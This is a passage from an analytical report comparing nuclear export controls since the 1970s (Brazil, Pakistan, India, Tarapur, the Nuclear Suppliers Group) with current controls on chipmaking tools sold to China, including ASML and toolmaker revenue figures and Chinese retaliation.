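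The Dutch and Japanese governments only partly copied the American rules. The American list of 2022 left out lithography, the field in which Dutch and Japanese companies were strongest. Japan initially had the widest rule on immersion machines, and the Dutch government moved closer to it in 2024.

The three countries' controls work too differently to be called aligned. The United States restricts almost anything that helps certain factories and limits what its citizens may do there. The Dutch and Japanese governments restrict particular machines and decide case by case, with no published presumption against China. Japan overhauled its separate controls on unlisted goods in October 2025. Hamamoto (2026), in a guide for exporters, found no newer amendment to the Japanese chip controls between February and 6 November 2026. The Dutch regulation still has no rule based on what a factory makes,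 so a Dutch company can sell an unlisted tool to an advanced Chinese factory on terms that an American competitor could not offer.

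## Commercial pressure: lost sales, rival sellers and retaliation

When a foreign rival takes an order that American companies have to refuse, the American companies lose the sale and the Chinese factory still gets its equipment. Governments that resist export controls often worry about this outcome, but restraint can do harm in other ways too. A supplier that refuses a sale loses the revenue even when no rival steps in. A buyer that controls something the supplier's country needs can also retaliate, often against companies that had no part in the refused sale. Compensation can replace a company's lost revenue, and a common rule can stop rivals from taking the order, but neither protects a country from retaliation.

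### West Germany's package for Brazil

On 27 June 1975, two months after the nuclear suppliers first met in London, West Germany signed an agreement to supply Brazil with eight power reactors over 15 years, plants for uranium enrichment and reprocessing, and training for Brazilian staff. *From Bonn with love* (Bandarra, 2021), an archival study of the agreement, puts its value at about 12 billion marks, which made it the largest single export in German history. Most of that money was probably for the reactors rather than the enrichment and reprocessing plants, which carried the proliferation risk.

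In the U.S. State Department's *Telegram 5604 From the Embassy in the Federal Republic of Germany*, American diplomats reported Bonn's view that Brazil would not buy the reactors without the sensitive plants. West Germany had a commercial interest in saying this, but American diplomats in Brazil saw much the same. The U.S. State Department's *Telegram 5292 From the Embassy in Brazil to the Department of State* explains that the United States had repeatedly refused to sell its own enrichment and reprocessing technology, which encouraged Brazil to try a German process that had never been proven in industry. Brazil also had trouble importing enriched uranium from the United States, which made it more eager to produce its own.

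The West Germans might well have lost the sale to Brazil without the sensitive technology. The American company Westinghouse had won the contract for Brazil's first power reactor, Angra 1, in 1971, with a cost per kilowatt-hour about 12 percent below the next cheapest bid. But Brazil was already comparing other partners. In April 1971 its ambassador in Bonn, Paulo Nogueira Batista, sent home a secret report, now in the Wilson Center's digital archive, that weighed buying enrichment technology from France against developing it with Germany. By 1975 West Germany could offer Brazil sensitive technology that Washington would not let American companies offer.

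The West German government had strong domestic reasons to want the sale. Helmut Schmidt, who became chancellor in 1974, was trying to revive exports and employment during an economic crisis. The government expected the agreement to create more than 100,000 jobs over 15 years. Bandarra's source for that figure is a letter from a nuclear engineering society, so it may be too high. The reactor builder Kraftwerk Union, a joint venture of Siemens and AEG, wanted to break into a market that General Electric and Westinghouse dominated. Its potential customers were mainly Brazil, Iran and South Africa, because it couldn't sell to the Eastern bloc and most Western industrial countries had their own reactor companies. The agreement also promised West Germany access to Brazilian uranium.

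Brazil would have preferred to enrich uranium with gas centrifuges, but West Germany shared that technology with Britain and the Netherlands through the consortium Urenco, and both partners vetoed the export. The three governments were complementary suppliers, since each one's consent was necessary. West Germany therefore offered the jet nozzle, a process developed at Karlsruhe. It forces uranium gas, mixed with a much lighter gas, around a tight curve, so that the heavier uranium-238 drifts outwards and the uranium-235 can be drawn off. West Germany wanted a large foreign project to make the process commercial because a 1954 treaty barred enrichment on its own soil. The process uses enormous amounts of electricity, and Peter Hermes, who led the West German negotiators, thought this inefficiency would make it hard to misuse, but South Africa later used nozzle technology to make nuclear explosives.

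The Americans objected early. The U.S. State Department's *Telegram 66020 From the Department of State to the Embassy* summarises a March 1975 meeting at which Fred Iklé, head of the American arms control agency, questioned Brazil's motives. Iklé pointed out that the United States had more than fifty reactors but no operating reprocessing plants. In the department's *Telegram 69772 From the Department of State to the Embassy*, officials also warned that the sale would set a precedent and pre-empt the common export rules they were trying to negotiate.

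Kissinger nevertheless did little to stop it, partly because he feared that if the West Germans withdrew, "Paris would step in". His fear was reasonable, since France had already held talks with Brazil. Schmidt later used a similar argument on the Dutch, who were holding up the enriched uranium that Urenco was to supply until Brazil could make its own. He warned them that Brazil might turn to the United States or France once its commitment expired on 31 March 1978. The Dutch settled that year for special controls on plutonium storage in Brazil.

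The contract was worth much less than its announced value. A CIA note on a visit to Bonn by the Brazilian president, Ernesto Geisel, reported that both governments were still committed to the reactors and to pilot enrichment and reprocessing plants, despite serious difficulties in Brazil's programme. The work slowed in the 1980s as both countries' priorities changed. Forty-five years after the signing, the partners had completed only one of the eight reactors, Angra 2, and nobody had shown that the jet-nozzle enrichment process was commercially viable. Bonn had quarrelled with its closest allies over revenue that mostly never came. It could not have known this in 1975, because a government deciding whether to approve an export has only the promised value to go by.

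### Does competition among suppliers spread the bomb?

Gall (1976) feared that the Brazilian agreement would start a new commercial rivalry over reactors and speed up the spread of nuclear weapons. Eliza Gheorghe's *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (2019) develops a general theory of such rivalry. Suppliers want market share and know that buyers can go elsewhere, so they compete by lowering prices, offering better products and relaxing the conditions of use. A bigger reactor makes more plutonium as well as more electricity, and a supplier known for strict inspections loses orders. The head of Canada's state reactor company asked, "Are we that desperate?!" because the country's campaign to sell reactors to Romania in the late 1960s was so generous.

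Gheorghe illustrates the buyer's advantage with some combinatorics. A buyer with access to ten suppliers that sets four of them against one another at a time can choose among

10! / (4! × 6!) = 210

different line-ups. With seven suppliers the number is 35. This probably exaggerates the value of having many suppliers, because a buyer gets most of its bargaining power from the first credible rival offer. France's interest in Brazil was enough to worry Kissinger.

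In Gheorghe's theory, only great powers can close the market, by organising the suppliers into a cartel that agrees on what to sell and under what safeguards. This is easiest when there is one great power and hardest when there are several in intense rivalry. To test the theory, Gheorghe identified the suppliers of 774 research reactors, 671 power reactors and 254 enrichment and reprocessing plants, using sources in eight languages and documents from twenty archives. The broad pattern in the data fits the theory.

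| Period | Great powers | New nuclear-armed states | New states per decade |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1945–1974 | Two, in intense rivalry | 7 | 2.3 |
| 1975–1990 | Two, in milder rivalry | 2 | 1.3 |
| 1991–2014 | One | 1, while South Africa gave up its weapons | 0.4 |

Sales of enrichment and reprocessing plants also fell steeply after 1975. Gheorghe's case studies show how buyers bargained. India let the British know about its talks with the French, and got a better reactor design on better terms than France had offered. Romania played British, French, American and Canadian suppliers off against one another. South Korea began looking for a reprocessing plant only around 1970, and lost its French supplier in 1976.

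The weak point in Gheorghe's argument is the claim that the Nuclear Suppliers Group caused the decline. Gheorghe writes that its members had to refrain from selling enrichment and reprocessing plants to countries that had none, and that after the Cold War they agreed to ban such sales. But the guidelines of 1978 and 1992 call only for restraint, and Elliott and Lodal expected the first set to permit the French sale to South Korea. By Gheorghe's own account, that sale collapsed because the United States pressed Seoul, Paris and Ottawa, and France gave way on condition that it was compensated. Gheorghe could answer that this is how a great power runs a cartel, but then American pressure caused the decline and the common rules may have contributed little.

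Gheorghe's data also exclude the trade in parts and count only sales of whole facilities. Pakistan bought many of its centrifuge parts abroad, and it was one of the two countries that acquired the bomb between 1975 and 1990, when the market was supposedly under control.

Early's (2020) review, *Article Review 136*, offers other explanations for the same decline. The Non-Proliferation Treaty and the institutions around it were growing stronger throughout the period, and suppliers learned from India's test which technologies they could not safely share. All of these changes happened at about the same time, and three periods and ten nuclear-armed states are too few to separate their effects. Early thinks the real test will be Gheorghe's prediction that sensitive sales and proliferation will increase as several great powers again compete, though it may take 10 to 20 years to judge that prediction.

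Researchers also differ on how much commerce matters compared with strategy. Kroenig (2009), in *Exporting the Bomb*, explains sensitive nuclear sales by the supplier's strategic position. The political scientist Lantis found that economic competition shaped suppliers' offers of civil nuclear cooperation at least as much as strategic goals did. These findings are compatible because selling a reactor and selling a reprocessing plant are different decisions. The Brazilian agreement included both kinds of sale, and Bonn's motives were mainly commercial and domestic.

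Brazil is an awkward case for the theory. Gheorghe's later book, *Market of Doom*, places it among the latecomers who faced coordinated discipline by the suppliers. The Urenco veto on centrifuges fits that description. But a founding member of the suppliers' group also contracted to supply Brazil with enrichment and reprocessing plants, and defended the contract as consistent with the group's guidelines. The part of the theory that holds up best is the narrower claim that, where suppliers are substitutes, a buyer needs only one other willing seller to get better terms.

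### How much toolmakers earn in China

Published figures for ASML's dependence on China disagree because some give China's share of net system sales and others give its share of total net sales. Net system sales are ASML's revenue from selling machines. Total net sales also include revenue from servicing and upgrading machines that customers already own. China's share of system sales has been higher than its share of total sales.

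| Year | China's share | Base | Approximate value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | 41 percent | System sales of €21.8 billion | €8.9 billion |
| 2024 | 36 percent | Total sales of €28.3 billion | €10.2 billion |
| 2025 | 33 percent | System sales of €24.5 billion | €8.1 billion |
| 2025 | 27 percent | Total sales of €32.7 billion | €8.8 billion |
| 2026, as forecast in January | about 20 percent | Total sales of €34 to €39 billion | €6.8 to €7.8 billion |

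The totals come from *Financial performance*, a chapter of ASML's 2025 annual report, and the values in the last column are calculated from them. Zacks' *ASML's Revenue Mix is Changing* gives the shares of system sales for both years, and TrendForce attributes the 33 percent figure to ASML's own presentation. CSIS uses a lower figure, 27 percent. Caixin's *ASML Expects China Revenue Drop Following Backlog-Fueled Surge* (2026) describes the 33 percent as a share of total sales, which would overstate ASML's revenue from China by about €2 billion.

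The mistake matters most when comparing years. On the same base, China's share of ASML's sales falls from 27 percent in 2025 to 20 percent in 2026. Using 33 percent for 2025 makes the share appear to fall by two-fifths. Because ASML expects its total sales to grow, its Chinese revenue falls by only about 12 to 23 percent, and the controls may not be the main cause of even that decline. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said that 20 percent was roughly China's share of the orders waiting for delivery, and the preceding years had been unusually strong.

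According to Caixin's *U.S. Lawmakers Urge Tougher Curbs on Chipmaking Gear Exports to China* (2025), a US House committee put China's share of 2024 revenue at 44 percent for Tokyo Electron and 36 percent for the American toolmaker Applied Materials. The committee also found that the two companies, together with ASML, Lam Research and KLA, sold $38 billion of products and services to China that year, 66 percent more than in 2022. This implies that the five companies' combined sales to China grew by about $15 billion, from about $23 billion, over the first two years of the controls.

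The toolmakers' accounts do not show the revenue they gave up. Without controls, China would have bought more machines, above all EUV machines, but nobody knows how many. Meanwhile, Chinese factories bought large amounts of equipment that remained legal, some of it probably because they expected tighter rules. In 2025, the first full year after the Dutch government extended its licence requirement to older immersion machines, ASML reported that its DUV business in China was stronger than expected. Its worldwide revenue from immersion machines rose by €0.6 billion.

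ASML also has other customers for much of what it makes. It expected non-EUV revenue to be about the same in 2026 as in 2025. Since China cannot buy EUV machines, nearly all the expected decline in Chinese machine sales must be in non-EUV machines, and the forecast implies that buyers elsewhere will make up most of it. EUV revenue was expected to rise strongly because of demand for AI chips. Losing some Chinese orders in 2026 therefore does less damage to ASML than its dependence on China suggests. Tokyo Electron, which got a larger share of its sales from China in 2024, may have been more exposed, depending on which of its tools the controls cover.

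### The fear of backfilling in the 2023 talks

Before the understanding of January 2023, Washington worried about competition from Tokyo Electron in etching and deposition, The Hague about Nikon in immersion machines, and Tokyo about ASML. The promise not to fill orders blocked by another country's controls was supposed to remove these fears.

The promise was easier to give for some tools than for others. If CSIS was right that only American companies could supply the 11 tool types on the American list, a Dutch or Japanese promise not to supply replacements sacrificed no existing sales, only possible sales of products that ASM International or Tokyo Electron might have developed later. But restricting immersion machines meant giving up orders that ASML and Nikon could already fill.

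ASML could also replace Nikon's sales more fully than Nikon could replace ASML's. Suppose, with invented figures, that Chinese factories want ten immersion machines a year and would buy eight from ASML and two from Nikon. If only the Netherlands refuses to sell and Nikon can build two extra machines, ASML loses eight sales and China gets four machines instead of ten. If only Japan refuses and ASML can build two more, Nikon loses both its sales and China still gets all ten. Japan therefore had more reason to insist on a joint rule, because a Dutch refusal would hurt China even without Japan, while a Japanese refusal alone would mostly shift sales to ASML. Nikon seems to have faced this disadvantage with older immersion machines until September 2024.

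It is hard to tell from the companies' sales how much backfilling has happened. Tokyo Electron's larger share of revenue from China in 2024 is consistent with it, but a single year's figures do not show whether the company won orders that American companies had to refuse or simply sold more of the tools that China needs for older chips. American complaints have continued anyway. According to CSIS, a stated aim of the MATCH Act is to close gaps that put American producers at a disadvantage.

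Supporters of tighter controls also argue that restraint is in the toolmakers' own commercial interest. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) quotes John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, as saying that Beijing will use ASML's machines to build its own industry and eventually push ASML out of the market. On this view, ASML would give up sales now to keep customers later. CSIS fears that further limits on DUV machines would instead give China more reason to develop its own. Both effects are plausible, but a company that reports its results every quarter will pay more attention to the sales it can make now.

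### What China has retaliated against

Brazil could reward West Germany with contracts, but it had few ways to punish the countries that refused to sell. China is itself a major supplier, so it can hurt a country by withholding minerals or components, and it has done so in disputes unrelated to chipmaking tools.

The Nexperia dispute of 2025 was only indirectly about export controls. Nexperia is a Chinese-owned company based in the Netherlands that makes simple, cheap chips for cars and other products. In September 2025 the United States issued a rule, since delayed, that extended its restrictions on listed companies to businesses at least 50 percent owned by those companies. CSIS writes that American pressure over this rule was part of the reason the Dutch government took control of Nexperia. China responded by halting exports of Nexperia's chips, and the resulting shortage forced Honda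 to shut down production in Mexico. In late October, after trade talks between Xi Jinping and Donald Trump, Beijing agreed to let the exports resume, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Dutch tech giant ASML posts bumper profits, eyes bright AI future* (2026).

China was responding to the Dutch intervention in a company, not to the Dutch licence rules for lithography machines. But the episode showed the Dutch government how retaliation over technology might work. It hurt carmakers, some of them on another continent, and talks between Washington and Beijing led to a resolution. ASML's Chinese business did better than expected that year. China had good reason not to disrupt that business, since CSIS estimates that Chinese companies can produce only about 1 percent of the lithography equipment the country needs.

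China's measures against Japan in 2026 relate mainly to Taiwan rather than to chip-tool controls. In November 2025 the Japanese prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, suggested that Japan's military could intervene if China used force against Taiwan, and relations have been strained since. Hsiao (2026), in *China adds 40 Japanese entities to export control and watch lists*, reported in June that China had put 20 Japanese organisations on its export control list and another 20 on a watchlist. China cited national security and the need to oversee exports of dual-use goods, which fits a military dispute over Taiwan.

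A measure that followed in September looks more like an answer to chip controls because it concerns a chipmaking material. Dichlorosilane is a gas that chip factories use to deposit thin films of silicon and other materials. ABC News' *Japan protests as China slaps new measures against exports* (2026) reports that companies importing it from Japan must now leave cash deposits of up to 99.2 percent of its value with Chinese customs. China says Japanese exporters were dumping the gas, or selling it at unfairly low prices, but it has yet to make a final ruling.

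The choice of product is weak evidence of a link to Japan's tool controls. Japan had last extended those controls in May 2025, more than a year earlier, but the quarrel over Taiwan was still going on. China may also have wanted to protect its own producers of the gas. The deposits also burden Chinese chip factories, because Japan is the leading producer of the ultrapure grade they need.

| Chinese measure | Who bears the cost | Probable cause | Link to controls on chipmaking tools |
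| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Halt to exports of Nexperia chips, 2025 | Carmakers, including Honda | Dutch takeover of the company | Indirect, through American pressure |
| Listing of 40 Japanese organisations, June 2026 | Japanese buyers of Chinese dual-use goods | Taiwan quarrel | None visible |
| Deposits on Japanese dichlorosilane, September 2026 | Japanese exporters and Chinese chip factories | Taiwan quarrel, protection of Chinese producers, or both | Weak |
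| Decrees against complying with foreign sanctions, 2026 | Foreign companies that break contracts in China | Foreign sanctions and export controls | Direct, if new controls stop sales or servicing |

The decrees could become the most serious of these measures for toolmakers. According to IO+, they threaten heavy penalties for foreign companies that break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions. The MATCH Act would end the servicing of machines already installed in China, so ASML might have to choose between breaking American or Chinese law. Estimates of the service revenue at risk usually range from $1 billion to $1.5 billion, but critics of the bill think up to $9 billion of Chinese sales could be in danger, which is roughly all of ASML's business there.

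### A single contract and a stream of orders

Spread evenly over its 15 years, the Brazilian agreement was worth 800 million marks a year. ASML's Chinese revenue in 2025 was about €8.8 billion. Even allowing for half a century of inflation, ASML had more money at stake each year, but the Dutch government was not necessarily under greater pressure than the West German one.

If West German officials were right about Brazil, refusing to supply a pilot reprocessing plant would have meant losing the sale of eight reactors as well. Kraftwerk Union had only two or three other promising foreign markets, so it could not replace the order. Once the two governments had signed the contract, Bonn had another reason to go through with it. In 1977, when Schmidt's ministers looked for a way out of the dispute with Washington, they started from the principle that West Germany must honour its agreements.

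The Dutch government can restrict ASML's sales in small steps. It can change the overlay limit in its regulation, stop one class of machine and leave the rest of ASML's Chinese business alone, as it did in 2023 and 2024. ASML can sell many of its machines elsewhere while demand is high. But the pressure is constant because China wants more machines every year and every new restriction threatens revenue that investors expect. The losses also fall on one company, Europe's largest technology company, while American losses are spread over Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, which compete with one another in some products.

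The two patterns also change the temptation to cheat in the repeated game described earlier. A reactor company can secure 15 years of work with one contract before the other suppliers can respond, whereas a toolmaker earns its extra revenue machine by machine and can lose the rest of it if competitors notice and start selling too.

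## Defections, exceptions and lawful sales

Suppliers had strong commercial reasons to sell, but few of the sales that alarmed other governments broke a promise. Whether a sale was a defection depends on what the seller had promised when it made the deal. It also matters whether the seller hid the sale, who objected and what happened next. Sellers and their critics often disagreed about what had been promised, because many contracts predated the rules and some rules were vague.

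### The French reprocessing plant for Pakistan

Pakistan began negotiating with France for a reprocessing plant in 1973. Spector (1984), in *Nuclear Proliferation Today*, dates the detailed contract with the French company Saint-Gobain Techniques Nouvelles (SGN) to October 1974, while Sarkar (2019), in *U.S. Policy to Curb West European Nuclear Exports, 1974-1978*, gives December. In either case, France had not yet promised the other suppliers anything, because their London talks did not begin until April 1975. According to the National Security Archive, the suppliers then left existing contracts like this one to bilateral discussions.

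The plant, at Chashma on the Indus, would cost about $60 million and process 100 tonnes of used fuel a year. Spector writes that this was more than five times what KANUPP, Pakistan's only power reactor, discharged. *Pakistan's Chashma Plutonium Separation Plant* (Albright and Kelleher-Vergantini, 2015) puts the reactor's discharge at about 100 tonnes a year, which would have matched the plant's capacity, but Spector is almost certainly right. KANUPP had an electrical capacity of 137 megawatts, so it produced about 450 megawatts of heat. At 7,000 megawatt-days per tonne, a typical figure for natural uranium fuel, it would have used about 19 tonnes a year if it ran four-fifths of the time. Officials of the French Atomic Energy Commission took part in the negotiations and could have calculated that the plant was much larger than KANUPP needed.

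In May 1976 President Giscard d'Estaing defended the sale to Pakistan on American television, saying it carried "all possible guarantees" against military use, the Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported. The guarantees were an inspection agreement that France, Pakistan and the IAEA had signed that March. It also required inspection of any other plant that Pakistan built with the same basic process over the next twenty years. The United States had voted for the agreement on the IAEA's board in February. A few weeks later Kissinger sent France a letter, preserved in the State Department's *Telegram 59655 From the Department of State to the Embassy in France*, asking it to cancel or at least delay the sale. The French foreign minister replied that Washington had had almost a year to take the matter up with Pakistan.

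France withdrew slowly from its contract to sell Pakistan a reprocessing plant. On 16 December 1976 it announced that it would sell no more such plants, but The Press' *French nuclear decision* (1976) reported that this would apparently not affect the contract with Pakistan. By early 1977 the French were telling others they were willing to cancel it, according to a British file summarised in *Pages 56-59 from FCO 66927* (2023). They wanted Pakistan to end it instead. Sarkar explains that the French government would then owe its own industry no compensation and would not seem to have given in to the Americans. In the spring of 1977 France still planned to ship the machine that chops up used fuel at the start of reprocessing. It changed course after American officials presented new evidence of Pakistan's intentions, and from June it delayed deliveries and added conditions. Pakistan still did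 not end the contract, and in August 1978 France stopped carrying it out.

Even then, France would not say publicly that its contract for the Pakistani plant was over. The State Department's *Smith-Jacomet Meeting* (1978) records a conversation that September between the American envoy Gerard Smith and André Jacomet, France's adviser on nonproliferation. Jacomet said the contract was over but refused to give an official assurance, even a confidential one, because he feared the Gaullist opposition would make an issue of it. He also said two French technicians were still at the site, helping with the shell of the building. Spector found that SGN staff were helping with construction as late as December 1979, and that several French suppliers were still filling Pakistani orders for the plant.

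Albright and Kelleher-Vergantini report that by 1978 SGN had given Pakistan substantial design information but none of the major separation equipment. This helps to reconcile two views reported in FAS's *Chasma CHASNUPP*. American officials played the plant down as "an empty shell", while sources after Pakistan's nuclear tests of 1998 called the know-how it had received "very considerable". Pakistan kept the drawings, resumed construction after 2000 and, judging by satellite images, may have brought the plant into operation by 2015.

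France later agreed to pay Pakistan compensation. The summary of another British file, *Pages 256-257 from FCO 177-540* (2023), adds that in 1990 the French president made a political commitment to supply Pakistan with a power reactor. France then refused to discuss the reactor further unless Pakistan joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted full-scope safeguards.

### Goods that the list left out

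West Germany sold India equipment that, unlike the French plant, was not on the Trigger List. After the Indian test, Canada and the United States refused to license compressors for a heavy-water plant at Kota. India turned to the West Berlin company Borsig, which made the same type under licence, and Bonn approved the export in July 1975. Sarkar reports that Borsig did not ask for safeguards because it feared that India would cancel the order. This was clearly backfilling, and West Germany was already taking part in the London talks, but the sale broke no commitment because the suppliers had not yet agreed on anything and these were ordinary industrial compressors.

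Pakistan used the same gap to equip its enrichment plant at Kahuta, for which the engineer Abdul Qadir Khan had taken secret centrifuge designs from the Netherlands. Spector lists some of the purchases:

- high-vacuum valves from one Swiss company;
- a unit for turning uranium compounds into gas and back from another, so large that it reportedly took three Hercules transport planes to deliver;
- more than sixty inverters from the British company Emerson Electric;
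- 6,500 hardened steel tubes from the Dutch company Van Doorne Transmissie.

Khan's theft was a crime, but the sales were arguably permissible because the items were not on the Trigger List. The Dutch government was reportedly worried about the tubes, but the company completed the sale. Swiss officials apparently did not try to stop their companies. When the United States spoke to other supplier governments about Pakistan's purchases in November 1978, a West German diplomat replied that his country's export controls were "more than adequate". The National Security Archive's *Early Phase of Campaign Brought U.S.-Pakistani Relations to Their "Lowest Ebb"* (2011) points out that Pakistan had already bought a good deal in West Germany.

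### Fuel for Tarapur

India's power station at Tarapur, north of Bombay, has two American-built reactors that run on low-enriched uranium. In 1963 the United States agreed to supply the fuel for thirty years. A 1978 American law barred nuclear exports to countries without full-scope safeguards, and India had inspectors at Tarapur but not at all of its other plants. In 1980 the Carter administration was still considering two licences for about 38 tons of fuel, and a U.S. Senate committee held hearings on them. American deliveries ended that year.

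France became the next supplier after Washington suggested it in July 1982, according to the Indian foreign minister's reply to parliament that October (Rajya Sabha, 1982). France agreed in November, a few hours before President Mitterrand arrived in India hoping to sell fighter aircraft. French insistence on strict safeguards had held up the agreement, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *France, India negotiate arms and trade deals*. The suppliers' guidelines at that time required inspection only of the exported item, so France was keeping its promises. Washington probably also worried that if it simply broke the 1963 agreement, India could argue that its own duties under that agreement, including inspection at Tarapur, had lapsed.

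Spare parts raised the same difficulty. In 1983 Secretary of State George Shultz promised that the United States would supply safety-related components for an Indian reactor if India could not get them elsewhere, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Shultz pledges India parts for A-unit if it needs them* (1983). To avoid a clash with Congress over the 1978 law, American officials first asked other countries to supply the parts.

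The group's full-scope condition of 1992 did not apply to existing contracts. France delivered fuel until its arrangement expired in October 1993 and did not renew it, as Down To Earth's *France stops supply of uranium* (1993) reported. China, which did not belong to the group and had made no promise to it, then supplied the station until India's nuclear tests of May 1998.

Russia belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group and had accepted its full-scope safeguards requirement in 1992. *Russia Reaffirms Nuclear Suppliers Group Commitment* (Rice, 2000) reports that in May 2000 President Putin amended the decree implementing that requirement, setting conditions for exports to countries without such safeguards. In August, Russia reportedly agreed to supply fuel to Tarapur. The other governments knew about the deal before any fuel was shipped. In December the State Department asked Russia to cancel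 it, and members of the group criticised the plan at a meeting, according to the Jamestown Foundation. The Arms Control Association reports that 32 of 34 members declared that the shipment would contradict Russia's commitments. The group then had 39 members, so a few apparently took no position.

Russia delivered the fuel early in 2001. State Department spokesman Reeker (2001), in *U.S. Deeply Regrets Russian Shipment of Uranium Fuel to India*, called the delivery a violation of Russia's commitments, and a Western diplomat quoted by the Acronym Institute called it "flagrant". Russia stayed in the group, and the guidelines contained no penalty that the other members could apply.

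In 2006 Russia prepared another delivery, and an official of its atomic energy agency said that the fuel fell under the exception for safety, according to Rediff's *Russia to supply N-fuel for Tarapur* (2006). Indian officials made the same argument in Rediff's *Russian fuel for Tarapur within NSG guidelines* (2006), but they also said that Tarapur urgently needed the fuel to avoid shutting down. A shutdown disrupts the electricity supply but isn't in itself dangerous, and operators shut reactors down to make them safer. An operator short of fuel might keep old fuel in the reactor too long, which would be a real risk, but could avoid that risk by shutting the reactor down. On Russia's reading, the exception would cover nearly any fuel for any inspected reactor, and little would remain of the 1992 rule.

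### The waiver for India

The United States objected only mildly to Russia's 2006 delivery of nuclear fuel to India, because it was already seeking permission for all suppliers to sell to India. India said it had asked Washington for the fuel first. In September 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its requirement for full-scope safeguards. India had promised to separate its civil plants from its military ones, open the civil plants to inspectors and continue its moratorium on nuclear tests. The waiver commits members to tell the group regularly which transfers to India they have approved.

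Some governments were reluctant, but none blocked the waiver, though any one of them could have under the consensus rule. It was therefore an exception in the strict sense. Members used it quickly. France, Russia and the United States completed cooperation agreements with India, and World Nuclear News' *India's first large uranium deal* reported a sale by the French company Areva and a Russian contract for Tarapur. The waiver allowed Russia to supply fuel to Tarapur, which Washington had called a violation in 2001.

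The waiver that let India import uranium helped India's power stations much more than its weapons programme, unless India planned to build many more plutonium reactors. Critics feared that imports would free India's own uranium for bombs. That was possible, since a shortage had forced India's power reactors to run below capacity, but a plutonium reactor needs little uranium. Running at 40 megawatts for 300 days a year, CIRUS generated 12,000 megawatt-days of heat. To produce weapons-grade plutonium, an operator removes the fuel after about 1,000 megawatt-days per tonne, so CIRUS would have used about 12 tonnes a year. India could have found that much without the waiver by generating slightly less electricity. A hundred tonnes of imports would free enough Indian uranium to run eight such reactors for a year.

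India's waiver probably did more damage to the rule. The full-scope condition was supposed to make a country choose between keeping uninspected plants and receiving foreign supplies, but the waiver allowed India to do both. In the commentary on the group's founding documents, Burr calls the waiver an exception that "haunts the nonproliferation regime". Pakistan, which had no waiver, applied to join the group in May 2016 and argued that it was qualified too.

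### Chinese reactors for Pakistan

China started building its first power reactor at Chashma in Pakistan, a copy of its own Qinshan-1, in August 1993, after France had refused to supply one without full-scope safeguards. It signed a memorandum for a second reactor in March 2003, and that December an official of Pakistan's atomic energy commission told AFP that the details were nearly settled. China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004. The group's 1992 rule requiring full-scope safeguards allowed existing contracts to run, so China had a reasonable case for completing the second reactor.

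The third and fourth reactors are harder to defend. Pakistan began building them between March 2010 and August 2011, according to Albright and Kelleher-Vergantini. China says it agreed to this cooperation before it joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group. It has not published an agreement that names the later reactors, and the report in Dawn described what China had agreed to in March 2003 as a single plant of 300 megawatts. This is weak evidence against China's position, because a framework agreement could have left room for more reactors. But if a general promise of cooperation counted as an existing contract, a new member could exempt decades of future sales from the group's rules.

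China later built two reactors of about 1,100 megawatts each near Karachi, which entered service in 2021 and 2022. Construction of a fifth reactor at Chashma began at the end of 2024. These reactors use a much larger, newer design that did not exist in 2003, which further weakens the argument from older agreements. The United States and some other members objected, but China kept building. The group could not have adopted a formal finding against China without China's consent.

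All four earlier Chashma reactors are under IAEA safeguards, so China has kept to the weaker standard of 1978. The sales also served China's rivalry with India. Hibbs (2017) argues in *A More Geopoliticized Nuclear Suppliers Group* that members' strategic interests now burden the group's most important decisions in a way they did not during the Cold War. The waiver for India and the reactors for Pakistan both fit this argument, though France and West Germany also had strategic reasons for some of their sales in the 1970s.

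### What five toolmakers sold to China

The best figures on sales of chipmaking tools come from *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a report published in October 2025 by the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. Over 11 months the committee collected self-reported sales data from Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA, ASML and Tokyo Electron, which together had about 83 percent of the world market in 2024. All five cooperated and had a chance to comment on the results. The annual totals are approximate because the companies' financial years differ. The committee converted euros and yen at fixed rates, which keeps exchange-rate changes from distorting the trend.

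The five toolmakers earned $38 billion in China in 2024, or 39 percent of their revenue, up from 25 percent in 2022. The committee fairly presents this as China's dependence on foreign tools, but its figures also imply that revenue outside China fell by roughly $9 billion. Total revenue rose only from about $92 billion to $97.5 billion, while revenue in China rose by $15 billion. The toolmakers probably had machines to spare because customers elsewhere were buying less.

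The committee was particularly concerned about "restricted" companies, which it defined as those that were on any of three American lists or had a known parent that was: the Commerce Department's Entity List, a Treasury list that limits investment, and the Defense Department's list of Chinese military companies. Only the Entity List requires export licences. Five restricted companies were among the 30 largest Chinese customers of every toolmaker: SMIC's Beijing company, the memory maker YMTC, and SwaySure, Pengxinxu and SiEn, which the committee links to Huawei. But the United States listed the last three only in December 2024, after most of the sales.

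| Sales in 2024 to companies already restricted at the time | Amount |
| --- | --- |
| Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA combined | $0.79 billion |
| Tokyo Electron | $1.23 billion |
| ASML | $2.98 billion |
| Total | $5.0 billion |

The total is about 13 percent of the $38 billion. American sales to restricted companies had fallen by 56 percent since 2022, or about $1 billion, while the combined sales of ASML and Tokyo Electron had more than tripled. Some of Tokyo Electron's gain was probably backfilling, since it competes directly with Lam and Applied Materials, but much of the combined increase cannot have replaced American sales. The two companies together gained at least $2.8 billion, and even if all of Tokyo Electron's $1.23 billion in sales was new business, more than half of the gain went to ASML, which mainly sells lithography machines that the American companies do not make.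 The lists of restricted companies also grew. YMTC was added in December 2022, so sales to it count in 2023 and 2024 but hardly at all in 2022.

The American companies could also sell to Chinese factories that were not yet on a list, and the House Select Committee on the CCP suspects that Lam did so in 2024. Restricted companies provided 29 percent of Lam's Chinese revenue in 2023 and 7 percent in 2024. With the companies that the United States had restricted by February 2025 included, the shares are 39 and 59 percent. Assuming that no company left the lists, the share from companies that were restricted only later therefore rose from 10 to 52 percent, or from about $0.4 billion to $3.3 billion. The timing does not prove that Lam was looking for substitutes, since these factories were new and needed equipment anyway. But the change shows how quickly sales can move between customers when a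 control applies only to named companies.

The committee said it had not looked for illegal conduct and did not accuse any company of breaking American, Dutch or Japanese law. Its report is partly an argument for much wider controls, but the figures are still useful because they come from the companies, some of which would not want to publicise them.

### Buying ahead of the rules

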